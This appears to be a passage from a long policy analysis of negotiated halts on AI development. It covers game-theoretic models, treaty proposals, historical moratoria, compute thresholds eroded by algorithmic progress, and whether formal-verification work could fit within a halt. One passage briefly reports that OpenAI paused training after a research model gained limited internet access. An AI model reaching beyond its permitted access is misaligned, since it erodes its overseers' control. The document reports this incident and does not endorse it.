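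In the repeated version of the model, the countries choose again each round until someone develops AGI. A country that sees its rival accelerate can respond by accelerating permanently, and this threat may deter both from accelerating first. This requires each country to be able to detect cheating. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and when the countries earn more from joint restraint than from joint acceleration until it arrives. It works badly near the end of the race, because a country that cheats and gets AGI first can't be punished in later rounds. Agreements would therefore be easier to keep if they began well before anyone was close to AGI.

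Root (2026), also writing for RAND, is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In Root's model, the United States and China can sabotage each other, and mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome of the basic game, although cooperation would produce the most growth. Repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and the prospect of a "wonder weapon" all make the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation could appear only once Root adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse and misalignment. Whether repetition helps therefore depends on what the players can do to each other between rounds, which Dalrymple's game leaves out.

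If each side can see that the other is complying, restraint should get easier as it goes on. After five years of a ten-year path, the players have only five left to wait, and the accident risk needed to keep them from breaking away falls from 34% to 20%. This holds only if the work stays on schedule. If ten years of work still remain after the first five, the required risk returns to 34%, and the players have less reason to believe the next estimate.

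Ammann's later doubts about international consensus are compatible with Dalrymple's model. In that model, restraint can fail even when it is in both players' interest, because mutual racing is also stable unless mainstream AI's accident risk is above about 93%.

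## How long a negotiated halt might last

Proposals for halting AI development range from a six-month pause to a permanent ban. Some would keep the restrictions in place until at least a set date, and others until a condition is met. A set date can arrive before researchers have made AI safe. Waiting for a condition avoids that problem only if governments are willing to wait as long as it takes, and in ARIA's model, rivals who put the accident risk of mainstream AI at 15% would wait less than four years.

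### What campaigners and legislators have proposed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists called on laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months", and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). No leading laboratory paused in response.

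In 2024, ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* proposed a ban of at least 20 years. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), which contains a complete draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out a scenario called "Plan A". The group thinks people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but not prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

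In September 2026 two members of the US Congress, Sanders and Casar, announced a bill, which they summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Congress has not passed it, and Axios called its level of support unclear in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

| Proposal | What would stop | Length | Date or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Date |
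| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Development of superintelligence | At least 20 years | Date |
| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Unlimited | Condition: evidence that people can build superintelligence safely |
| Plan A, 2026 | Superintelligence throughout, and more capable AI from the mid-2030s | Until about 2040 | Target date, subject to confidence that AI is aligned |
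| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Superintelligence | Permanent | Neither |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Other advanced AI development | Not stated | Condition: a new US regulator has rules and reviews in place |

The bill's temporary pause has the easiest condition to meet, because a government can set up a regulator without solving any scientific problem. The permanent ban is harder to interpret because Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. In November 2026, Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that some existing systems already meet that definition. The bill would bind only developers under US law, though it would make international agreements a goal of US policy.

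Sanders had already proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in March 2026. It would end only when Congress passed AI legislation that expressly lifted it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Aguirre's plan to cap computation allows a much earlier end. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, he suggests that the United States begin with a unilateral pause on training above 10²⁷ operations and warn other countries that it may lift the pause if they do not take similar steps.

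### Why 20 years, and why 2040

Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, calls the 20 years "essentially a forcing function" in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. With a definite number, planners have to check whether their measures would prevent superintelligence for that long. Miotti chose 20 because governments are slow to build institutions and big projects overrun, and he thinks a determined effort could finish sooner. The figure is therefore a generous allowance for both the politics and the science, and is not based on an estimate of how long the safety research would take.

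Miotti's ban would also cost less than a freeze on all AI. He expects that most labour could be automated during those 20 years without superintelligence. Countries would earn a good deal while they waited, which in ARIA's model makes them willing to wait somewhat longer.

Scher and colleagues set no end date for the halt because nobody knows how hard it will be to align a superintelligence with human interests. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they plan for a halt that could last decades. They suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that the methods work, controls on misuse are strong, and a cautious project under global monitoring is ready to build superintelligence. If governments adopted those conditions, the halt would continue for years after the first technical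 success, such as a proof certificate for one system.

A state could leave the draft treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues say these exit requirements go beyond any they could readily find in earlier treaties. They also note that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions, so a strict exit clause can't guarantee that a halt will last.

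How long a halt lasts depends as much on which countries join as on its terms. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they estimated that another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The gap between the United States and China may have narrowed since then. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best Chinese model with downloadable weights about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

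The AI Futures Project planned for a deal that would eventually fail. In Plan A, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of AI chips, and so delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why it does not aim for a longer delay:

- Arms-control agreements tend to break down, so the parties should get what they want from this one within a decade or two.
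- Inspectors would find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project that used the other 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.
- Better chips and algorithms would eventually let somebody train a dangerous AI on the hardware of a university department, which inspectors could easily miss.
- Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help prevent would continue in the meantime.

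Most of Plan A is a slowdown rather than a halt. From the early 2030s, companies would train better models under a ceiling that both countries raised at the same rate. They would stop in the mid-2030s, when AI was about as capable as the most gifted people, and use those models to work on alignment. Alexander says this stage should take about ten years, but in the scenario it ends by around 2040, after roughly five. Governments would then hand some control to AI, but only if they were very certain it was aligned, so 2040 is a guess at when they would be that certain.

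Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, also wants to limit the damage if the deal collapses. Under the plan described in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side could destroy computing capacity that the other had built since the deal, for instance with a remote kill switch, so neither country could use the years under the deal to prepare for a faster race.

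### How earlier restraints ended

The closest parallel to a halt between rivals is the nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on a test ban in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and the United States offered to stop testing for a year during the talks. After two final Soviet tests in early November, all three countries stopped testing, without a signed agreement or inspections. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first.

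The negotiators could not agree on inspections. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first nuclear bomb in February 1960, and by the summer of 1961 the superpowers were in a crisis over Berlin. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August that it would resume testing and exploded a bomb two days later, ending a moratorium that had lasted two years and ten months.

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists in July to prepare for tests, while his diplomats were still in Geneva. They carried out dozens that autumn, including the largest man-made explosion ever. The United States resumed underground testing within about two weeks, but atmospheric testing took almost eight months. An AI developer that prepared in secret could gain a similar head start, because a data centre running permitted models can switch to training new ones. Scher and colleagues estimate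 that if countries dismantled their AI chips and the industry that makes them, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose instead to keep the chips running under inspection because existing AI is useful, and accepted that a cheat could then move faster.

In 1963 the same three countries signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Scher and colleagues note that it left out underground tests, which were hard to detect. The treaty is still in force, so the failure of an informal moratorium did not prevent a lasting agreement on the tests that each side could check.

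In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One example was giving bacteria antibiotic resistance that they did not have in nature. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. The pause ended after seven months, in February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on precautions that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. They kept a ban on some of the most dangerous work, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

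One of those precautions was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The first strain that the US National Institutes of Health approved for this purpose was not ready until 1976. Scientists thus ended the general pause before they had all the safety technology, and made only the riskier experiments wait for it.

The third case concerns "gain-of-function" research, which can make a virus more dangerous. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new work of this kind on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause was to last until the government adopted a policy for reviewing such research, though it exempted some projects along the way. Advisers spent years assessing the risks and benefits, and officials lifted the pause in December 2017, after three years and two months. Influenza researchers had announced an earlier pause in January 2012, on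 experiments that made bird flu easier to transmit. They planned for 60 days, but the discussion took longer than they expected and the pause lasted a year.

The recombinant DNA pause and the funding pause ended because the people who had started them were satisfied with new rules. They are therefore reasonable guides to the Sanders–Casar pause, which also depends on rules, but poor guides to MIRI's treaty, whose main condition is a scientific result. Neither pause faced a rival who stood to gain a decisive military or commercial lead by ignoring it.

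Formal treaties can last much longer but still end early. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty came into force in 1988 with no expiry date, and the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under it by 1991. The United States withdrew in 2019, after 31 years, citing Russian violations. In the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, several of the limits on Iran's programme were due to last 10 to 15 years. The deal took effect in January 2016, and President Trump withdrew the United States two years and four months later, in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Verification can detect violations, but it doesn't stop a new government from withdrawing because it dislikes the deal.

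AI companies have also paused on their own. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI chose when to stop and restart rather than negotiating a halt, and its competitors carried on. The pauses show that a leading company can stop for about two weeks, but not that it would stay stopped for years. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said in early 2026 that they would support slowing down if other countries did too, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

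### How far five cases can guide us

The five negotiated or collective restraints lasted seven months, two years and four months, two years and ten months, three years and two months, and 31 years. The middle figure is a weak forecast for AI because five cases leave the typical length very uncertain. If the five were a random sample of all such restraints, each would have an even chance of lasting longer than the true median, and the chance that all five fell on the same side of it would be 1 in 16. We could then be 94% confident that the median lay between seven months and 31 years. Every proposal in the table that sets a date, except the six-month letter, falls within that range, so the range gives little basis for choosing between them.

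The cases aren't a random sample either, because all five are restraints that ended. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. Including cases like that would make the typical duration longer. But a treaty can stay in force without restraining all its parties. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, and for many of those years the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme in breach of it.

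AI also differs from these technologies in ways that could make a halt harder or easier to keep. Instruments can detect a nuclear test from far away, but not a small training run. Companies also have more reason to resist a halt, because a better AI model can earn billions and a bigger hydrogen bomb could not. But training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few factories can make, so a small group of governments could control the supply. Based on this history, a halt of two or three years seems achievable, and one of 20 or more years seems possible but hard to keep. The precedents aren't enough to estimate a probability for either.

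### How better algorithms wear down a limit on computing power

A halt could also lose its effect even if everyone obeyed it. Most of the proposals limit the number of operations used to train a model, because inspectors can count chips but have no way to measure intelligence. Miotti calls computing power a very good proxy for intelligence, but still only a proxy. Researchers keep finding better training methods and data, so they can train equally capable models with fewer operations.

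Suppose that an ability needs *R* times the permitted number of operations when the halt begins, and that training becomes *g* times more efficient every year. After *t* years, the ability needs only *R*/*g*^*t* times the permitted number. It fits under the limit when that ratio falls to 1, which happens after

*t* = log *R* / log *g*

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that now needs 100 times the permitted computing power would fit under the limit in about 2.6 years (log 100 / log 6). Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year, which gives 4.2 years. For comparison, the last column of the table assumes that a halt slows the improvement to 1.5-fold a year.

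| Operations needed at the start, relative to the limit | Sixfold a year | Threefold a year | 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.3 years | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 100 times | 2.6 years | 4.2 years | 11 years |
| 1,000 times | 3.9 years | 6.3 years | 17 years |
| 10,000 times | 5.1 years | 8.4 years | 23 years |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He also wrote that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ operations would have permitted all the models trained with fewer than 10²⁶.

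MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations is much stricter, but a model that takes 10²⁶ to train exceeds it by only a factor of 100. If a halt began at the end of 2026 and efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a company could legally train an equally capable model by the middle of 2029. By early 2032, training one would take only 10²² operations, and MIRI's draft requires neither approval nor monitoring below that level. The draft lets people keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can perform 10²² operations in just over a week.

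That would not by itself be a catastrophe, because the draft allows people to keep using existing models. The danger is that more capable models would follow by the same route. A model that would take 10²⁸ operations today, 10,000 times MIRI's limit, would fall under the limit after about five years.

Governments could lower the limit, as both Aguirre and MIRI propose. To hold AI abilities constant, they would have to divide both the limit and the number of chips that people may keep unmonitored by six every year. An allowance of sixteen chips would shrink to one in about a year and a half, or in two and a half years if progress were threefold a year. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. They warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that monitoring those would be feasible or desirable.

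The sixfold rate is probably too high for a halt that governments enforce well. Ho and colleagues measured it while companies were spending heavily on research and testing their ideas in large training runs. Kaplan writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in abilities, but also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A limit on computing power should therefore slow the discovery of better algorithms too. One commenter on *AI 2040* thought heavy restrictions on the chip supply could provide 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, even if researchers could still improve their algorithms. The commenter gave no calculation, but the last column of the table shows that a figure in that range is possible if progress slows enough.

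Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average rate doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone reduced the operations needed by a factor of about 7.2. That is nearly two years' progress at threefold a year. A halt that looked secure at one annual review could therefore be close to failure by the next.

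### Restraining the research as well

A halt could restrain research on algorithms as well as computing power, as MIRI's draft does. The draft would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, helps developers avoid inspection by spreading training across many small sites, or improves AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. If the ban slowed algorithmic progress from sixfold to 1.5-fold a year, the 100-fold margin would last 11 years instead of 2.6.

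Scher and colleagues think such a ban is enforceable because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. Inspectors could interview these people and track where they worked, and whistleblowers could be offered asylum. An international centre founded in the 1990s set a precedent for employing them elsewhere by paying former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues concede that inspectors might miss a handful of researchers developing a new kind of AI on ordinary computers. Underground nuclear tests were similarly hard to detect, and the negotiators of the 1963 test ban treaty left them out.

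Existing AI models could also do some of the banned research. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the models available in August of that year did not obviously seem capable enough to make a substantial difference. By the end of 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. A halt that began now would therefore have to control how people used existing models as well as whether they trained new ones. Scher and colleagues say this would require more invasive measures.

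The AI Futures Project proposes to slow research by making it public. If every company had to publish its training methods, none could profit from keeping a discovery secret, so companies would have less reason to look for one. A commenter on *AI 2040* objected that researchers have always freely shared most of their important ideas, including the transformer, and that a published discovery could let anyone build superintelligence on modest hardware. The commenter wanted to penalize sharing advanced methods and require security clearances for the people who worked on them. Kokotajlo replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but that he was open to them if governments had the will and could reduce the harm.

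Another participant pointed out that secret violations could threaten the deal. If American and Chinese officials were stationed in each other's laboratories and a very efficient method emerged, both governments would know it and each could use it in a hidden data centre. The halt would then last only while both governments feared superintelligence enough not to use the method, even if each suspected the other of using it.

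## Whether the work would fit inside a halt

Published figures settle only part of the comparison between the research and a halt, and they leave open the part that matters most to a government deciding how long to wait. In the table, researchers start from nothing on the first day of the halt and everything goes to plan. "Fits" means a published plan would finish before the halt ends. "Does not fit" means some necessary step would take longer than the halt, judging by a published plan or a project's record.

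| Endpoint | Six months | Three years | Ten years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow demonstration in a physical domain | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| General workflow | Does not fit | Does not fit | No published basis | No published basis |
| End of the acute risk period | Does not fit | Does not fit | No published basis | No published basis |

A demonstration within three years is the closest case, missing by six months because ARIA's plan allowed three and a half years. With ten years, the work could take almost three times as long as ARIA planned and still finish. But both comparisons rely on a plan that nobody has completed. If verified software counted as a demonstration, even six months would be enough, because Google DeepMind's agents took four weeks to prove key security properties of Signal. A government that wanted an early success could choose that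 kind of demonstration, though it would learn little about physical systems.

A general workflow needs a modelling language and supporting software, and ARIA scheduled both for about 38 months after the programme began. That schedule rules out finishing the workflow within three years. In Dalrymple's account, the end of the acute risk period depends on many systems built with such a workflow, so the period can't end before the workflow is ready.

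Dalrymple's figures of 10 and 15 years don't justify writing "fits" in the bottom right-hand cell, although both are below 20. The 10-year figure is an assumption, and the 15-year figure is a ceiling on what rivals might accept. His chart also has a point at 30 years, for what people currently expect, and treating one point as a forecast while ignoring the other would be arbitrary. His figures also depend on developers using superhuman AI under restrictions, and a halt might stop them from building it. Bengio's remark that his path won't take a decade covers only the technical work.

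### What a freeze would leave researchers to work with

These plans assume that AI will keep improving during the work. A halt would stop that improvement but could still allow the use of existing models, as MIRI's draft treaty does.

Dalrymple's first thesis relies on AI assistants that can do modelling at or near human level. In 2023, Kolly and Segerie called the open agency architecture "impossible right now" because no such models existed. AI has since closed most of the gap for proofs about software and mathematics. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, lists several AI-assisted results from the summer of 2026 alone in its history of Lean. In July, people working with AI submitted a 1.2-million-line disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186,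 and the proof has a version in Lean.

Expectations have changed just as fast. In April 2026, Signal, the Lean FRO and the Beneficial AI Foundation announced a project to verify Signal's protocol and code in Lean. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, calls the project a "moonshot". DeepMind's proofs came seven months after the announcement, and few people would now call the project a moonshot, even though the proofs cover only selected properties of the compiled app and don't complete it.

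A freeze at the end of 2026 would therefore leave researchers with AI that can do most of the proving for software, but not AI that has built a world model a grid operator trusts. ARIA cancelled its £18m machine-learning award because it expected companies to supply the missing abilities. Any that companies had not supplied by the start of the halt would again need their own programme.

Researchers might still get more out of a frozen model through better prompting and organisation. One reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post reports disagreeing with Dalrymple about how far this can go. Dalrymple was more optimistic that AI systems built before mid-2024 could run a Tesla factory for a year, without people, at more than a tenth of its normal productivity. The tests on seL4's theorems give his view some support, because a program for repair and search helped the models tested by He and colleagues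 prove many more of them. But a checker gives instant feedback on a proof, while finding errors in a model of a factory or a grid means waiting to see how the real system behaves.

A freeze would also have some advantages. Ammann is unsure whether leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030", and how much AI can help depends on that. If the models stopped changing, people would have years to learn their faults. Toolmakers could also plan further ahead. Lean FRO (2026) has replaced its yearly roadmaps with six-month ones because the field changes too quickly.

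Opponents of a pause sometimes argue that alignment research achieved little before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose AI to study. This argument is weak against a freeze, because researchers could still study the models of 2026, but it is stronger against a halt that takes those models away.

### What a stricter halt would take away

If governments also restricted the use of existing models, verification would again take roughly as much labor as it did before AI assistance. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. ARIA's schedule assumed AI assistance throughout, so it would no longer support "fits" in the ten-year column, even for a demonstration. The entry would become "no published basis".

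Governments could license AI for verification and forbid it for AI research, but the two uses overlap. ARIA hopes AI companies will train their models on its tools, and a task that teaches a model to verify firewalls may also improve its general reasoning. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would have to decide whether such a task counts as banned research.

Limits on training would affect the programmes very differently. MIRI's draft requires no approval or monitoring for training that uses less than 10²² operations. Training a neural network takes roughly six operations per parameter for each example, so a controller with 100 million parameters, the size ARIA had in mind, could learn from about 17 trillion examples before reaching that level, which is more than almost any controller would need.

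Bengio, however, expects his agent to need about as much compute as the most advanced models. If that meant 10²⁶ operations, it would be 100 times MIRI's limit. A halt would give LawZero time to catch up with the leading companies, but it would also forbid LawZero to train the system it wanted to build. Governments could grant an exemption, but a suspicious rival would worry about any organisation allowed to train at that scale. A guardrail as capable as the AI it watches would face the same problem, though a smaller one might not.

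### How many people could do the work

Estimates of the workforce are rough. Kleppmann (2025) estimates in *Prediction* that "maybe a few hundred people in the world" can write proofs like seL4's, but calls this a wild guess. *The Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, 2020) points to a similar number of senior specialists in the wider field. Its organisers listed 230 key people and kept 170 because the volume had no room for more. The list was never meant to include everyone who can do the work, so it gives only a minimum.

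In early 2025 Dalrymple told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that about 57 mathematicians were working on the theory for ARIA's programme. Many were specialists in the mathematics of the modelling language and not necessarily suited to verifying an operating system.

The best growth figures come from Lean. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) reports that only one person besides de Moura added code to it for several years after 2015. De Moura reports that the organisation behind Lean now has 19 members. The Lean community's chat forum passed 5,000 members in November 2021 and 10,000 in September 2024, growing about 28% a year.

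Suppose that 300 people can write such proofs and that their number grows at the same rate. If they all worked on nothing else during a three-year halt, they would supply about 1,300 person-years, half of what a million lines of code would take at seL4's full rate. Over ten years they would supply about 13,000 person-years, so without AI a longer halt would help both by giving people more time and by letting the field train more of them. The growth rate is probably too high for experts, because training one takes much longer than joining a forum. A doctoral student who started on the first day of a three-year halt would be unlikely to finish before it ended.

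AI has changed which skills are scarce. Traytel produced a long proof in a branch of mathematics he said he did not understand, and over 50 university courses had taught Lean by May 2025, so a project with good AI models should be able to find enough people to supervise proofs. It still needs grid engineers who know how a grid fails and can judge whether a specification would prevent those failures, and a halt on AI development would not free any of them from their current work.

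A halt would release some AI researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. If a fifth of them spent a three-year halt on this work, they would add 3,000 person-years, ten times what ARIA's £59m would buy at £200,000 per person-year. These researchers would be well suited to training controllers, building modelling assistants and managing large groups of AI agents. Most would have to learn the formal mathematics, and nearly all would depend on other people's knowledge of the grid.

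They would also be expensive. ARIA's cybersecurity grants leave a team of three roughly £400,000 per person-year after compute, and at that rate 3,000 person-years would cost £1.2bn. Many of them might never become available, because the companies would still need staff to run and sell existing models under a freeze. A halt that restricted the use of models would free more staff, but they would lose the AI that made them productive.

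Governments might want to employ these researchers anyway, because they could otherwise continue banned research in secret. A public verification programme would give them a legal job that inspectors could easily observe. Former Soviet weapons scientists were worth paying for the same reason.

### Who would pay during a halt

The wish to train better models is now an important commercial reason to fund formal proof, and a halt would remove it. The Lean FRO's history lists a donation from Harmonic, a start-up that calls its prover a "mathematical superintelligence", and the launch of Axiom, whose stated goal is a "quantitative super-intelligence". Under a halt, investors who backed such companies for what their next models might do would have less reason to continue.

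Other demand for proofs would survive a halt. Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty* describes how the company replaced the software that authorises a billion requests a second to its cloud services with a version it had proved correct. Amazon has wanted proofs of this kind since at least 2016, for reasons unrelated to training AI. It also uses automated reasoning to check code that AI writes, and would presumably continue while customers could still use existing models. If companies could no longer compete by releasing more capable models, some might compete on reliability instead, which would help sustain the demand.

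None of this commercial demand pays for a world model of an epidemic, and it doesn't guarantee that the shared tools will survive. The Lean FRO depends on philanthropy. In July 2026 Amazon gave it the largest donation it had ever received, but it has to support itself from August 2028, so a halt that began that year would come at a difficult time for it.

A halt on large training runs would free many chips, but the gatekeeper approach could use only some of them, because more compute can widen a search for proofs but can't supply failure records that a factory never kept. LawZero's agent could use the chips if governments allowed it.

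The terms of the halt would also affect companies' motives. If it ended on a fixed date, a company that wanted to resume training could wait. If it ended only when somebody showed that AI was safe, the company would have a strong reason to pay for the work and an equally strong reason to lobby for a weak specification. Under the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill, no proof would allow companies to build superintelligence, so the commercial return would have to come from other uses, such as running a power grid more cheaply.

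Public money would have to cover much of the cost. ARIA, Canada and Germany have committed a total of up to about £220m to Safeguarded AI and LawZero, less than a fifth of the cost of employing a thousand former AI lab researchers for three years. Governments that had accepted the economic cost of a halt could afford the difference. Whether they would fund this approach depends partly on whether advocates of a halt ask them to.

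### Advocates who want something else from a halt

PauseAI and Tegmark want proof of safety before anyone builds the most powerful systems. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI also advocate a halt, but they believe that people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence, according to a footnote quoted in the discussion of the institute's strategy update, MIRI (2024). They would rather use the time to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

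In an exchange that a commenter copied into the discussion of MIRI's 2024 update, Yudkowsky says he no longer believes that civilisation as it stands would reach alignment "with 30-50 years of hard work", because institutions cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work. If he is right, even a twenty-year halt would be too short. However, he offers no calculation, and he is talking about alignment in general.

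Guaranteed-safe AI partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint, since anyone can check a certificate without trusting whoever found it. But people still have to judge the specification and the world model, and there the complaint applies in full. If the specification were bad, an impressive certificate would make the bogus work especially convincing.

Wei, the other participant in the exchange, replied that if policymakers can't judge alignment research, they can't tell whether Yudkowsky is right about its difficulty either. Wei suggested giving other reasons for a pause as well, and also worried that apparent progress on alignment could undermine a campaign built on its difficulty. Similarly, a successful demonstration on one power grid could persuade governments to lift a halt years before anyone had a general workflow.

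MIRI itself prioritises a halt over alignment research. A commenter on its June 2024 newsletter objected that a pause helps because people use the extra time for something in particular, and asked why the institute wouldn't sponsor the research. The reply was that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its main aims were to make a halt likelier and to improve public understanding. Its leaders no longer had enough hope in its older mathematical work on the theory of idealised agents to keep supporting it.

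Some people would prefer to develop AI a little further before stopping. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* discusses building human-level AI, using it on the world's major problems, and pausing before superintelligence. Research on guaranteed-safe AI would then have better AI assistants than it would under a freeze in 2026. But the human-level AI would already have to be safe enough, and the pause would have to begin just in time.

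Plan A follows a similar order. *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario in which tens of billions of researcher-years go into alignment once the AI doing the research is trustworthy. For comparison, a major weather centre may have used 10,000 person-years in half a century. Even then, Alexander presents AI that people can prove things about as the best case. In the meantime, the plan's safety depends mainly on guarded data centres and constant monitoring.

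### A toolkit ready on the first day

The quick certification of the Riemann proof shows how valuable preparation can be. It relied on a statement already in Mathlib, a library that mathematicians had been building since 2017. If they had started the library only when Alpöge released his proof, nobody would have known for a long time whether the theorem was the right one.

Suppose governments agree on a three-year halt and want a certified grid controller by the end. ARIA's original schedule allows about 38 months for the toolkit, up to 15 months to learn a domain and draft models by hand, and about 18 months to build a product. Some of this work overlaps, so the total is 42 months.

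| | Toolkit begun on the first day | Toolkit finished beforehand | Toolkit and draft models finished beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolkit ready | Month 38 | Before the halt | Before the halt |
| Models drafted | Month 15 | Month 15 | Before the halt |
| Controller ready | Month 42 | Month 33 | Month 18 |
| Margin in a 36-month halt | Six months late | Three months | Eighteen months |

Finishing the toolkit first makes the work fit inside the halt, but only just. At HASH, validation against real data had hardly begun after a year of modelling. If validation took the grid team six months longer than planned, the controller would arrive three months after the halt ended. If draft models were ready as well, the same delay would still leave a year to run the controller alongside the existing one and compare them.

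AI makes the toolkit the less urgent of the two. ARIA allowed only about four months between finishing the software and finishing the products, so a team that started on the first day would meet the deadline if AI cut the time to build the toolkit from 38 months to 32. That seems achievable given how quickly AI now writes and verifies software, although the mathematical theory behind the modelling language might not speed up as much. It is much harder to speed up getting suppliers to share their records or waiting for enough equipment to fail.

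Preparatory work would also have to be maintained, because nobody knows when a halt would begin. When Lean's developers produced a new version of the language, its community had to convert the whole of Mathlib. They finished in July 2023, more than two years after creating the new repository. World models would need similar conversions, and new measurements whenever the grid changed. Somebody would have to pay for all of this before a halt began, and in early 2026 ARIA cancelled the £8.4m funding call that would have developed its first draft models further.
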